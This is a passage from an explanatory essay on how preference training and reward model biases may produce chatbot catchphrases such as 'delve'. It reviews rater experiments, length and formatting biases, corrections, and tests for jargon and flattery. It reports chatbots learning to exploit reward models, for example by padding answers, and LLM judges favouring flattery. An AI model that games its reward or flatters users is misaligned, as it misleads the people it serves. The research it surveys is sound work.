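Even a 52% preference among raters for words like "intricate" may be enough to make a chatbot overuse them. The most direct way to look for such a preference is to show people pairs of texts, one with the words and one without. Juzek and Ward, a computational linguist and a philosopher of science at Florida State University, have done this twice.

### Finding the words and looking for their source

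For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward first needed a list of words that had probably spread because of chatbots. They built it in three steps:

1. They compared word frequencies in PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common. Starting with the steepest increases, they set aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 without one.
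2. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. They noted which words it used significantly more than the original authors had.
3. They kept the words that were on both lists.

This left 21 "focal words", including "delves", "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing".

The base model's training data is unlikely to be the main cause of ChatGPT's overuse of "delves". OpenAI keeps that data secret, so Juzek and Ward searched four plausible sources: PubMed, abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, Wikipedia, and a collection made up mostly of news. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words, while the word appeared not much more than three times per million in any of the four collections. A few focal words fit this pattern less well; "surpasses", for example, was more common in the arXiv abstracts than in ChatGPT's. The search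 could not cover the example answers used in SFT.

To see what later training changes, Juzek and Ward turned to Meta's Llama 2, which is available both as a base model and as a finished chatbot. They gave both versions the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and calculated per-word entropy, their measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. For the base version, the two kinds of text were about equally unpredictable, at 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. For the Chat version, both figures were lower, but ChatGPT's abstracts had dropped further, to 0.886, compared with 1.051 for the human ones. Two later generations of Llama showed the same pattern more weakly:

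| Model | Drop in entropy from base to chat, human abstracts | Drop for ChatGPT's abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.565 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3 | 0.688 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.123 | 0.185 |

The base and chat versions share an architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference. But the chat versions went through both SFT and preference optimization, and the comparison can't separate their effects. It also can't isolate the effect of the focal words, since ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways.

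### A first experiment with raters

Juzek and Ward then tested raters directly. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write two abstracts for each of 200 papers. For one version, the prompt suggested four random focal words, and ChatGPT had to revise until at least three of them appeared. For the other, the prompt banned all the focal words and 21 more overused words. They picked 30 pairs of similar length, and in half of these, the version with focal words had "delve" in its first sentence. They recruited 201 people in India to rate the pairs and had 607 ratings after exclusions.

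Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). When the version with focal words opened with "delve", they chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance with only about 300 ratings. Detecting a true 52% preference with 80% probability would take about 4,900 independent ratings, eight times as many as this experiment had.

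Forcing the overused words into an abstract can also make it worse. In an abstract about blood pressure after a spinal injury, the version with more of these words contains the odd claim that its findings "surpass previous knowledge". Juzek and Ward acknowledge the problem and recommend generating the pairs differently.

By 2024 "delve" was notorious online, and Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants recognized it as a sign of AI writing. The raters whose choices shaped the first ChatGPT in 2022 could not have made that association. Even with better pairs, then, new ratings of a famous catchphrase are poor evidence about the preference that may have produced it.

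### A larger experiment

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, changed both how they chose the words and how they made the pairs. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to Llama 3.2 3B Base and to its finished version, Instruct, and had each model write the rest. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. Each model wrote a little over two million words, so 0.6 per million is only one or two uses, and the exact size of the increase for "nuanced" means little. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did. The list includes accidents such as "radar", which Instruct repeated from a few abstracts about radar, but as a whole it captures overuse well, because Instruct also used 813 of the words significantly more than the human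 authors had in the real second halves.

Juzek and Ward think the most plausible cause of these differences is preference optimization, which for Llama 3 means DPO. They argue that no other difference between the two models, including SFT, is known to produce such overuse. But Parikh found that SFT was the largest single step toward common answers, which makes it harder to rule out SFT as a cause.

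A follow-up, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extends the comparison to six model families. It scores each word by taking the finished model's excess use over human writers or over the base model, whichever is smaller, and subtracting any excess the base model already had over human writers. If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the finished model's, the score is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. "Furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial" score highly. "Suggest" does not, because the base models overused it about as much as the finished ones did, so neither SFT nor preference optimization is needed to explain its overuse. The measure can't distinguish which of those two stages was responsible for the high-scoring words.

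For the new rating experiment, Juzek and Ward scored each word by its percentage increase in frequency from Base to Instruct, and each text by the sum of its words' scores. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set, so that no prompt forced particular words into the text. They discarded abstracts that contained any of the 21 focal words or fell outside 90–110 words, which left 8,710. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one and used the 30 pairs with the largest score differences.

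Because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, Juzek and Ward recruited their 400 participants there, in countries where English is an official language or widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa. Each participant was asked to judge 20 of the pairs. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 people for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too quickly and 11 for completing too few pairs. The remaining 213 gave 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

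These participants chose the word-rich abstract 52.4% of the time and the other abstract 47.6% of the time.

### How strong is the evidence?

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, based mainly on a chi-square test (p < 0.01). That test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but they came from only 30 pairs of abstracts. If one abstract is better than its partner for reasons unrelated to the overused words, that will influence all of the pair's roughly 135 ratings. Each participant also made about 19 of the ratings.

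They also fitted a mixed model, which is meant to allow for differences between pairs and between participants. It estimates the preference at 0.524 and reports a z-value of 33.2, which is the number of standard errors between the estimate and a comparison value. However, the comparison value here is zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose a word-rich abstract. The relevant comparison is with 0.5. Juzek and Ward don't report it, but it follows from their figures:

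standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.0158

z against 0.5 = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

A z-value of 1.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard. The 95% interval runs from about 49.3% to 55.5%. The result leans toward a preference for the word-rich abstracts but does not rule out indifference among raters.

The two ends of that interval would have opposite effects on a chatbot. With β at 0.05, a 49.3% preference would cut the odds of the favored wording by about 40%, while a 55.5% preference would multiply them by about 80. The experiment measured a preference for many such words at once. If five words contributed equally to the 52.4%, the preference for each would be about 50.5%, and training would make each word only about 1.5 times as common.

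Participants chose the word-rich abstract less often when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase from Base to Instruct. They chose it 46.6% of the time in those pairs, compared with 54.5% in the others. These averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had. Without the pairs containing "nuanced", the evidence for a preference would be stronger, with the average a little over two standard errors above 50%. But the researchers noticed this difference only after seeing the data, and differences found that way often fail to replicate.

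The two abstracts in a pair may also differ in every sentence, because Llama wrote each one separately from a list of keywords. For instance, "firstly" and "secondly" are high-scoring words, and an abstract that contains them may simply be better organized. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs for other stylistic differences, such as "It's not about X, it's about Y". They saw no clear pattern but could not exclude one.

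It is hard to say which way the exclusions pushed the result. Inattentive participants mostly add noise, and other online studies have lost similar shares of participants. But one of Juzek and Ward's explanations is that raters skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. By excluding the least careful readers, they may have removed the people who did this most. The task was also unusual, since few people who rate chatbot answers compare biomedical abstracts.

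Other experiments compare whole texts instead of testing particular words, and their results depend heavily on the readers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 28 readers trained in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers favored human writing for its quality by nearly eight to one, while the general readers chose the AI writing in 50–62% of trials, depending on the model. Developers who hired such different raters could end up with reward models that score style differently.

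### Did "delve" come from African raters?

A popular theory holds that ChatGPT learned "delve" from workers in Africa. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes an April 2024 Guardian column in which Alex Hern stated that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that the workers who trained chatbots had passed it on. In some versions of the theory, the country is Kenya, where OpenAI used low-paid workers to make ChatGPT less toxic.

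Earlier that month, the investor Paul Graham had called "delve" a sign that ChatGPT had written a text, in a post that drew more than 17 million views. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. Their replies are good evidence that the word is ordinary in Nigerian English, but they don't show that it is more common there than elsewhere.

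Two searches have failed to find the supposed difference. Juzek and Ward looked for their focal words in the International Corpus of English, which samples the English of many countries, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety. This is a weak test, because most of the national samples hold only about a million words. In the news collection Juzek and Ward searched for their first study, "delve" appears about twice per million words. At that rate, each national sample would contain about two uses, so chance could easily hide a real twofold difference.

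Ugwuanyi searched a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries. This is better evidence, but news writing may differ from the business English Hern had in mind. The collection also includes recent years, when chatbots may have affected the national rates. Across all countries, "delve into" never exceeded 1.69 uses per million words between 2018 and 2022, then rose to 4.68 in 2023.

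A regional dialect of English is also a less likely explanation for chatbot vocabulary in general because chatbots show similar habits in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete news sentences and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's 100,000 endings and in 16 of the human ones. Verbs with similar meanings were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. The finding does not refute the dialect theory because, as Juzek notes, preferences learned mainly in English could spread to other languages.

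Neither rating experiment tested the theory directly. The first recruited only in India, and the second recruited mostly Africans but had no comparison group and left out every abstract containing "delve". A fair test would have people from Nigeria, Kenya, Britain and the United States judge the same pairs, though the reputation of "delve" might still affect their choices.

Even if Hern is right about the dialect, "delve" may not reveal a reward model bias. In the column, the workers "provided examples of input and output" in their own English, which describes writing example answers. The chatbot could have learned the word from those answers in SFT, without any rater preferring it.

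### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favor some wording simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. People tend to like text that is conventional and easy to process, so they may choose the more predictable of two equally good answers. The researchers measure a text's typicality by the probability a base model assigns to it.

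They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted this relationship:

log-odds that A gets the higher helpfulness rating = α × (average log-probability per token of A − that of B)

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Being one standard deviation more typical than the other answer raised an answer's odds of getting the higher rating by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47, which would increase a 50% chance to about 59%.

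Zhang and colleagues then checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6–61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. Only two of these datasets rely on human raters alone, and in those two the range was 51.6–60.8%.

The evidence that raters prefer more predictable answers is much stronger than the evidence that they prefer particular overused words. It is less clear that this preference is a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in quality, and the more predictable one may also be clearer or more complete.

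Zhang and colleagues also calculate how typicality bias would affect training. If the reward includes α times the log-probability of the whole answer, then for equally good answers, the optimal chatbot's probabilities are proportional to the reference model's raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7. If the reference model produces two equally good answers in a ratio of 60 to 40, the trained chatbot produces them in a ratio of about 94 to 6.

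These numbers exaggerate the effect for longer answers. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula applies it to the total. For a 100-token answer, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the power falls to about 1.06 and the split is only 61 to 39.

Typicality bias, a preference for predictable wording, could help explain why chatbots overuse words that were already common. In the comparison of six model families, the most overused words included "study", "research" and "finding", and *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* interprets this as models amplifying typical scientific wording. The bias does not explain "delves" well, because the word appeared only about once in every five million words of PubMed abstracts in 2020, and a rater with this bias would usually have preferred "examines".

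## Length and formatting, the best-studied reward model biases

Length is the clearest known case of a reward model bias becoming a chatbot habit. A computer can measure the length of any answer exactly, and a researcher can pad or trim an answer while keeping most of its content. Researchers could therefore trace the bias from the preference data through the reward model to the finished chatbot, well before anyone tried this with a phrase. Formatting is almost as easy to study, since bold can be removed without changing the words.

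### From the preference data to the chatbot

By 2023, developers had noticed that chatbots gave longer answers after reinforcement learning, but most treated this as a quirk of the PPO algorithm. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, looked for the cause by training Llama 7B models in three settings:

| Setting | Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after PPO |
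| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 |
| RLCD (conversations) | A model prompted to write good and bad answers | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 |

"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each bin. If training had mostly improved the content, answers of the same length should have scored higher afterwards. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained once length was held constant. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

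WebGPT had the smallest length imbalance in its data but the strongest link between length and reward, so the size of a bias in the data is a poor guide to its size in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that length was an easy pattern to learn from choices that were otherwise hard to predict. On most training pairs, the reward model never became confident about which answer was better. When it did, it usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter one. The WebGPT reward model matched the raters' choices 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer.

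The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting chatbots with the SFT models they started from. The chatbots trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Those trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

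If the simulated raters liked long answers, that would explain only part of the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than training on length did (141 tokens compared with 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the chatbot had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, rewarding length also produced other features that nobody had rewarded.

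DPO also lengthens answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used a dialogue dataset from Anthropic in which chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, a small model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Answers were longer at lower β, as expected from the formula for the optimal chatbot.

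### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended this work to formatting. (This is a different team from the one that studied typicality bias.) They collected chatbot answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed the feature, and had reward models and LLM judges compare the two versions. With 200 pairs per feature and ties counted as half a win, an unbiased model should choose the version with the feature about 50% of the time. The results for four of the seven models were:

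| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link | Affirmative tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

All four strongly favored bold text but differed on almost everything else. The affirmative tone column matters most for catchphrases because it is the only one about wording, and its figures range from 28.5% to 88.8%. A public reward model is therefore weak evidence about the one used to train a particular chatbot.

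Human raters shared some of these preferences. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers, the winning answers were longer and contained more bold text and lists. GPT-4 usually favored these features more strongly, and it also favored emojis and links, which the human raters did not.

Zhang and colleagues next tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started with at most 71,600 preference pairs, removed every example containing bold text or lists, and added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

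| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, about 100 pairs at most, was enough to create a clear preference for lists. But these pairs were unusually easy to learn from because the responses in each pair differed only in formatting and the list was always preferred, whereas real preference data is much less consistent.

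When the researchers used these reward models to train chatbots, bold text and lists became more common. This happened even with the reward model that had seen no formatted examples, so a feature can become more common during training even after it is removed from the preference data. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, as in PPO, than when it trained on a fixed set of pairs with DPO. With new answers, each small increase in formatting gives the reward model more formatted text to score highly in the next round.

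### Correcting for length and style

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Park and colleagues worked out what this means for DPO. For two answers A and B, ordinary DPO takes the reward difference d in the Bradley–Terry model to be

d = β × ln(p_A / p_ref,A) − β × ln(p_B / p_ref,B)

Here p and p_ref are again the chatbot's and the reference model's probabilities. The corrected version adds a term for length:

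d = β × ln(p_A / p_ref,A) − β × ln(p_B / p_ref,B) + α × (length of A − length of B)

The new term accounts for the part of the preference that length can explain, so the chatbot's probabilities only have to account for the rest.

Suppose raters choose A over B 75% of the time and A is 100 tokens longer. To predict 75%, d has to be ln(3), or about 1.10. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO fits this by raising the ratio of A's probability to B's to about 59,000 times its value in the reference model. With α at 0.01, the length term supplies 1.00 of the 1.10, so the ratio has to rise to only about 2.7 times its reference value. If A were 100 tokens shorter, the length term would be −1.00, and the change in the ratio would have to supply 2.10. Pairs in which the shorter answer wins therefore have more influence on the chatbot.

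On the dialogue data, this correction brought answer lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. To compare quality more fairly, Park and colleagues tested the corrected chatbots against ordinary DPO chatbots that had a higher β and wrote answers of about the same average length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected ones won more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a related method that shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

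The developer has to choose α, and the formula doesn't separate raters' preference for extra words from their preference for extra information. If α is too high, the chatbot learns to leave out useful detail.

Another approach splits the reward model's score in two. *ODIN* (2024) trains one part to capture length and the other to capture quality, so that together they predict raters' choices. The developer discards the length part before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues adapted this to formatting and found it worked less well for rare features. Their training method relied on the correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words in each batch of answers. Fewer than 2% of answers contained bold text, so many batches had none, and the correlation was meaningless in those batches.

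Correcting for bold text reduced the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 98.3% to 84.2%. Correcting for lists, which were about 20 times as common as bold text, caused no such drop. The researchers then grouped the pairs that contained bold text and skipped the correction elsewhere. Accuracy recovered to 98.0%, and the preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%.

Leaderboards needed corrections too, because their judges share these biases. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that the baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when they asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They fitted a regression that separates the effect of length from the effects of the model and the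 prompt, then used it to calculate the win rate for answers of equal length. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and brought the leaderboard's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Chatbot Arena's operators published their own style control in 2024, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* cites. Zhang and colleagues similarly re-ranked chatbots with a reward model corrected for bold text and lists. Several Llama models dropped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first.

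### How strong are the biases now?

Recent tests suggest that length bias now varies more between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school math problems, each with a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length. They then expanded the correct answer from about 171 words to 477 without changing the result. An older reward model, which had done no better than chance on the original pairs, chose the correct answer much more often once it was longer. Several newer models chose it less often, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

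The older bias toward longer answers is still visible on everyday questions. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which one answer was at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted, but the user chose the shorter one. Five public reward models agreed with the user in 20–51% of cases, or 33% on average. This average exaggerates the bias because the researchers picked only cases where the user went against length. Some of those votes were probably careless or unusual, and even an unbiased reward model would disagree with them. The differences between reward models are more informative, since all five judged the same pairs.

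One of those five agreed with users only 23% of the time, although it belongs to the same Skywork V2 series as three of the four newer models in the math test. Both results could hold if a reward model penalizes padding in a math solution but still favors longer, more elaborate answers to open questions. A single figure for "length bias" may therefore be a poor predictor of how a reward model will behave on other prompts.

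Liu and colleagues also show that such a bias can change a chatbot's answers. They trained Qwen3-4B twice, once against one of these reward models as released and once against a version edited to depend less on length, formatting and similar features. Answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from the second run slightly higher for quality. Because the runs differed only in the reward, the gap in length is good evidence that the reward model's biases caused most of the growth. It doesn't isolate length bias, since the edit could reduce several biases at once.

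LLM judges also vary in these biases. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content. Each model's score was the share of times it chose the formatted or longer version minus the share of times it chose the other. A score of zero means no bias, and +1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer version.

| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
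| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in five languages, also found that judges vary widely in their preference for longer answers. GPT-4o-mini's preference was 11.3 percentage points stronger than that of human raters, while Phi-4-mini's was 2.0 points weaker.

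### Aren't longer answers often better?

A longer answer may deserve a higher reward. In the tomato example, the longer answer mentioned nitrogen, which a gardener might well need to know about. Lists can also make instructions easier to follow. A correlation between length and reward therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is biased, and neither do longer answers after training.

Controlled comparisons separate useful length from padding. Soumik used pairs in which the longer answer added nothing important and pairs in which the shorter answer was cut off partway. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of the cut-off pairs. A judge such as Llama 3.3 can therefore recognize useful length and still have a bias toward padding. Fein and colleagues' math test works similarly, because making a correct solution nearly three times as long does not make it more correct.

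Another way to answer the objection is to ask people about the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for 100 pairs per feature, with three people judging each pair. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The paper compared these two rewrites, instead of an original and an edited answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of cases and the more structured one in 89.5%. People liked structure about as much as the reward models did but liked extra length less, so length was the bigger problem despite its lower figure.

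The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples that marked these features as undesirable. Their disagreement with people fell by 3.4 percentage points for length but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, because the retraining removed a preference that people shared.

Soumik's results on formatting suggest the opposite. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The larger study deserves more weight, but the two studies used different texts, and a list that helps with a recipe may be annoying in a condolence letter. Whether a preference for formatting is a bias therefore depends on the question and the reader.

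These methods are more reliable for detecting a bias than for confirming that a correction has removed it. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had merely moved to another feature.

### From length to phrases

The research on length makes the reward model explanation of catchphrases much more plausible. It shows that a modest imbalance in preference data can produce a strong preference in a reward model, and that training can turn that preference into a conspicuous habit. Longer answers can also make a phrase seem more common when the reward model has no preference for it. If answers become 2.3 times as long, as they did on WebGPT, a rare phrase used at the same rate per 1,000 words will appear in roughly 2.3 times as many answers. Researchers who count answers containing a phrase therefore need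 to correct for length.

Phrases are much rarer, however. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of answers, independently of the prompt. Only about 2% of pairs will then have it in one answer but not the other. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that is about 2,000 pairs, whereas almost all 100,000 differ in length. Reliably detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900 ratings, so even this dataset would be too small to reliably show that raters preferred the phrase by that margin.

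A reward model can still learn a preference about a rare phrase. If raters were indifferent to the phrase, chance alone would split those 2,000 choices at least 51% to 49% in either direction more than a third of the time. A reward model that exactly fitted a 51% split in the phrase's favor would give it a bonus of 0.04, which multiplies its odds by 7.4 when β is 0.02. Among thousands of possible phrases, some would get a larger bonus by chance. Real reward models also learn from similar wordings, which probably reduces this noise somewhat. Still, a catchphrase could reveal a reward model bias that reflects no human preference.

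Phrases are also harder to study because they depend on context. Almost any answer can be longer or contain bold text, but "aren't just" only fits where there is a weaker claim to go beyond. *SteerRM* (2026) found internal features in reward models that respond to formatting marks, such as those for bold text, and that carry over from one model to another. A sentence pattern with many possible wordings may have no such simple internal feature. It is also harder to remove without changing the meaning. Removing the asterisks from a bold warning about overwatering leaves the warning intact, but removing "aren't just" changes what the sentence says, as replacing the "rather than" clauses did.

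## Testing reward models for biases in wording

Wording is harder to isolate than formatting, but researchers can isolate it well enough to test whether a reward model responds to it. In a counterfactual test, they rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, such as jargon, and score both versions with the reward model. They also ask people which version is better, because a preference that people share may not be a bias.

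### One pair, step by step

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates its test with a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

Suppose a reward model gives the plain answer a score of 2.1 and the jargon version 2.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 0.4 predicts that 60% of raters would choose the jargon version. Three people then read both versions, and two of them choose the plain one. The researchers calculate two rates over many such pairs, and this pair counts toward both. The skew is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more jargon. The miscalibration rate is how often the version it scores higher differs from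 the one most people choose.

Neither rate accounts for the size of the gap. A gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 4, although the smaller one would barely affect training.

The example also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The jargon version is six words longer and adds the claim that exercise breaks down fat. Comparing two GPT-4o rewrites, one with the jargon added and one with it removed, helps cancel out the changes GPT-4o tends to make in any rewrite, but not the changes that come with the jargon.

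### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

The study tested four open reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for jargon and flattery.

On average, the reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, while a majority of people chose it in only 20.9% of pairs. The reward models had no overall preference for jargon, but they didn't share people's dislike of it. They disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. If the two sets of choices had these rates but were unrelated, they would differ on about 49% of pairs. This suggests that such a reward model would not push a chatbot strongly toward jargon, but would do little to remove jargon the chatbot had learned from its example answers.

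The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and again disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. This result is harder to interpret, because some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure, which these models strongly favor. The rewrite instructions asked for brief mentions of many related aspects, which encourages lists. One of the vague answers in the paper uses labeled points such as "Data Utilization" instead of ordinary prose, though a shorter sample is a plain sentence. The human judgments are also less independent, because the questions required expertise and three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves. They could probably tell which version they had designed to be vague.

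In the sample pair on exercise, the flattering version adds "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which is close to Claude Code's old catchphrase. People chose the flattering versions about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the LLM judges roughly 75–85% of the time. Using these judges instead of human raters to label preference data could therefore produce a more flattering chatbot.

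However, the raters hardly agreed with one another about flattery. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three made the same choice in about 22% of the flattery pairs, while three coin flips would match 25% of the time. The majority vote on a given flattery pair is therefore mostly noise, so the reward models' 40.6% disagreement with it is hard to interpret. Raters were unanimous on about 32% of the jargon pairs and 57% of the vagueness pairs.

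### The training data and a partial fix

All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none.

If a reward model attributed that whole imbalance to jargon, it would give jargon a bonus of about 0.18, enough to multiply its odds by about six when β is 0.1. Yet the reward models favored jargon less than half the time in the counterfactual test. This may be because jargon tends to accompany expertise in real answers, and the reward models had learned to reward the expertise. A rewrite changes the vocabulary but adds no expertise. If that explanation is right, counting how often a phrase appears in chosen and rejected answers can greatly overstate how much a reward model rewards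 the phrase itself.

The reward models still relied on the five surface features more than people did. On the test pairs, the average correlation between a response having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

To reduce these biases, the researchers retrained the reward models on new pairs of answers. They took pairs in which neither answer contained jargon, had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected answer, and kept the original verdict. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The table shows the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

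| Feature | How often reward models chose it | Disagreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Even those may not carry over fully to ordinary answers, because GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and the test pairs from the same instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognize the kind of jargon GPT-4o writes. In the training pairs, the answer with jargon was always labeled worse, although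 people preferred it in about a fifth of the test pairs.

### Hedges and agreement

Fein and colleagues tested a fixed string of words, which is closer to a catchphrase. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and replaced "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", so little else can differ between the two versions.

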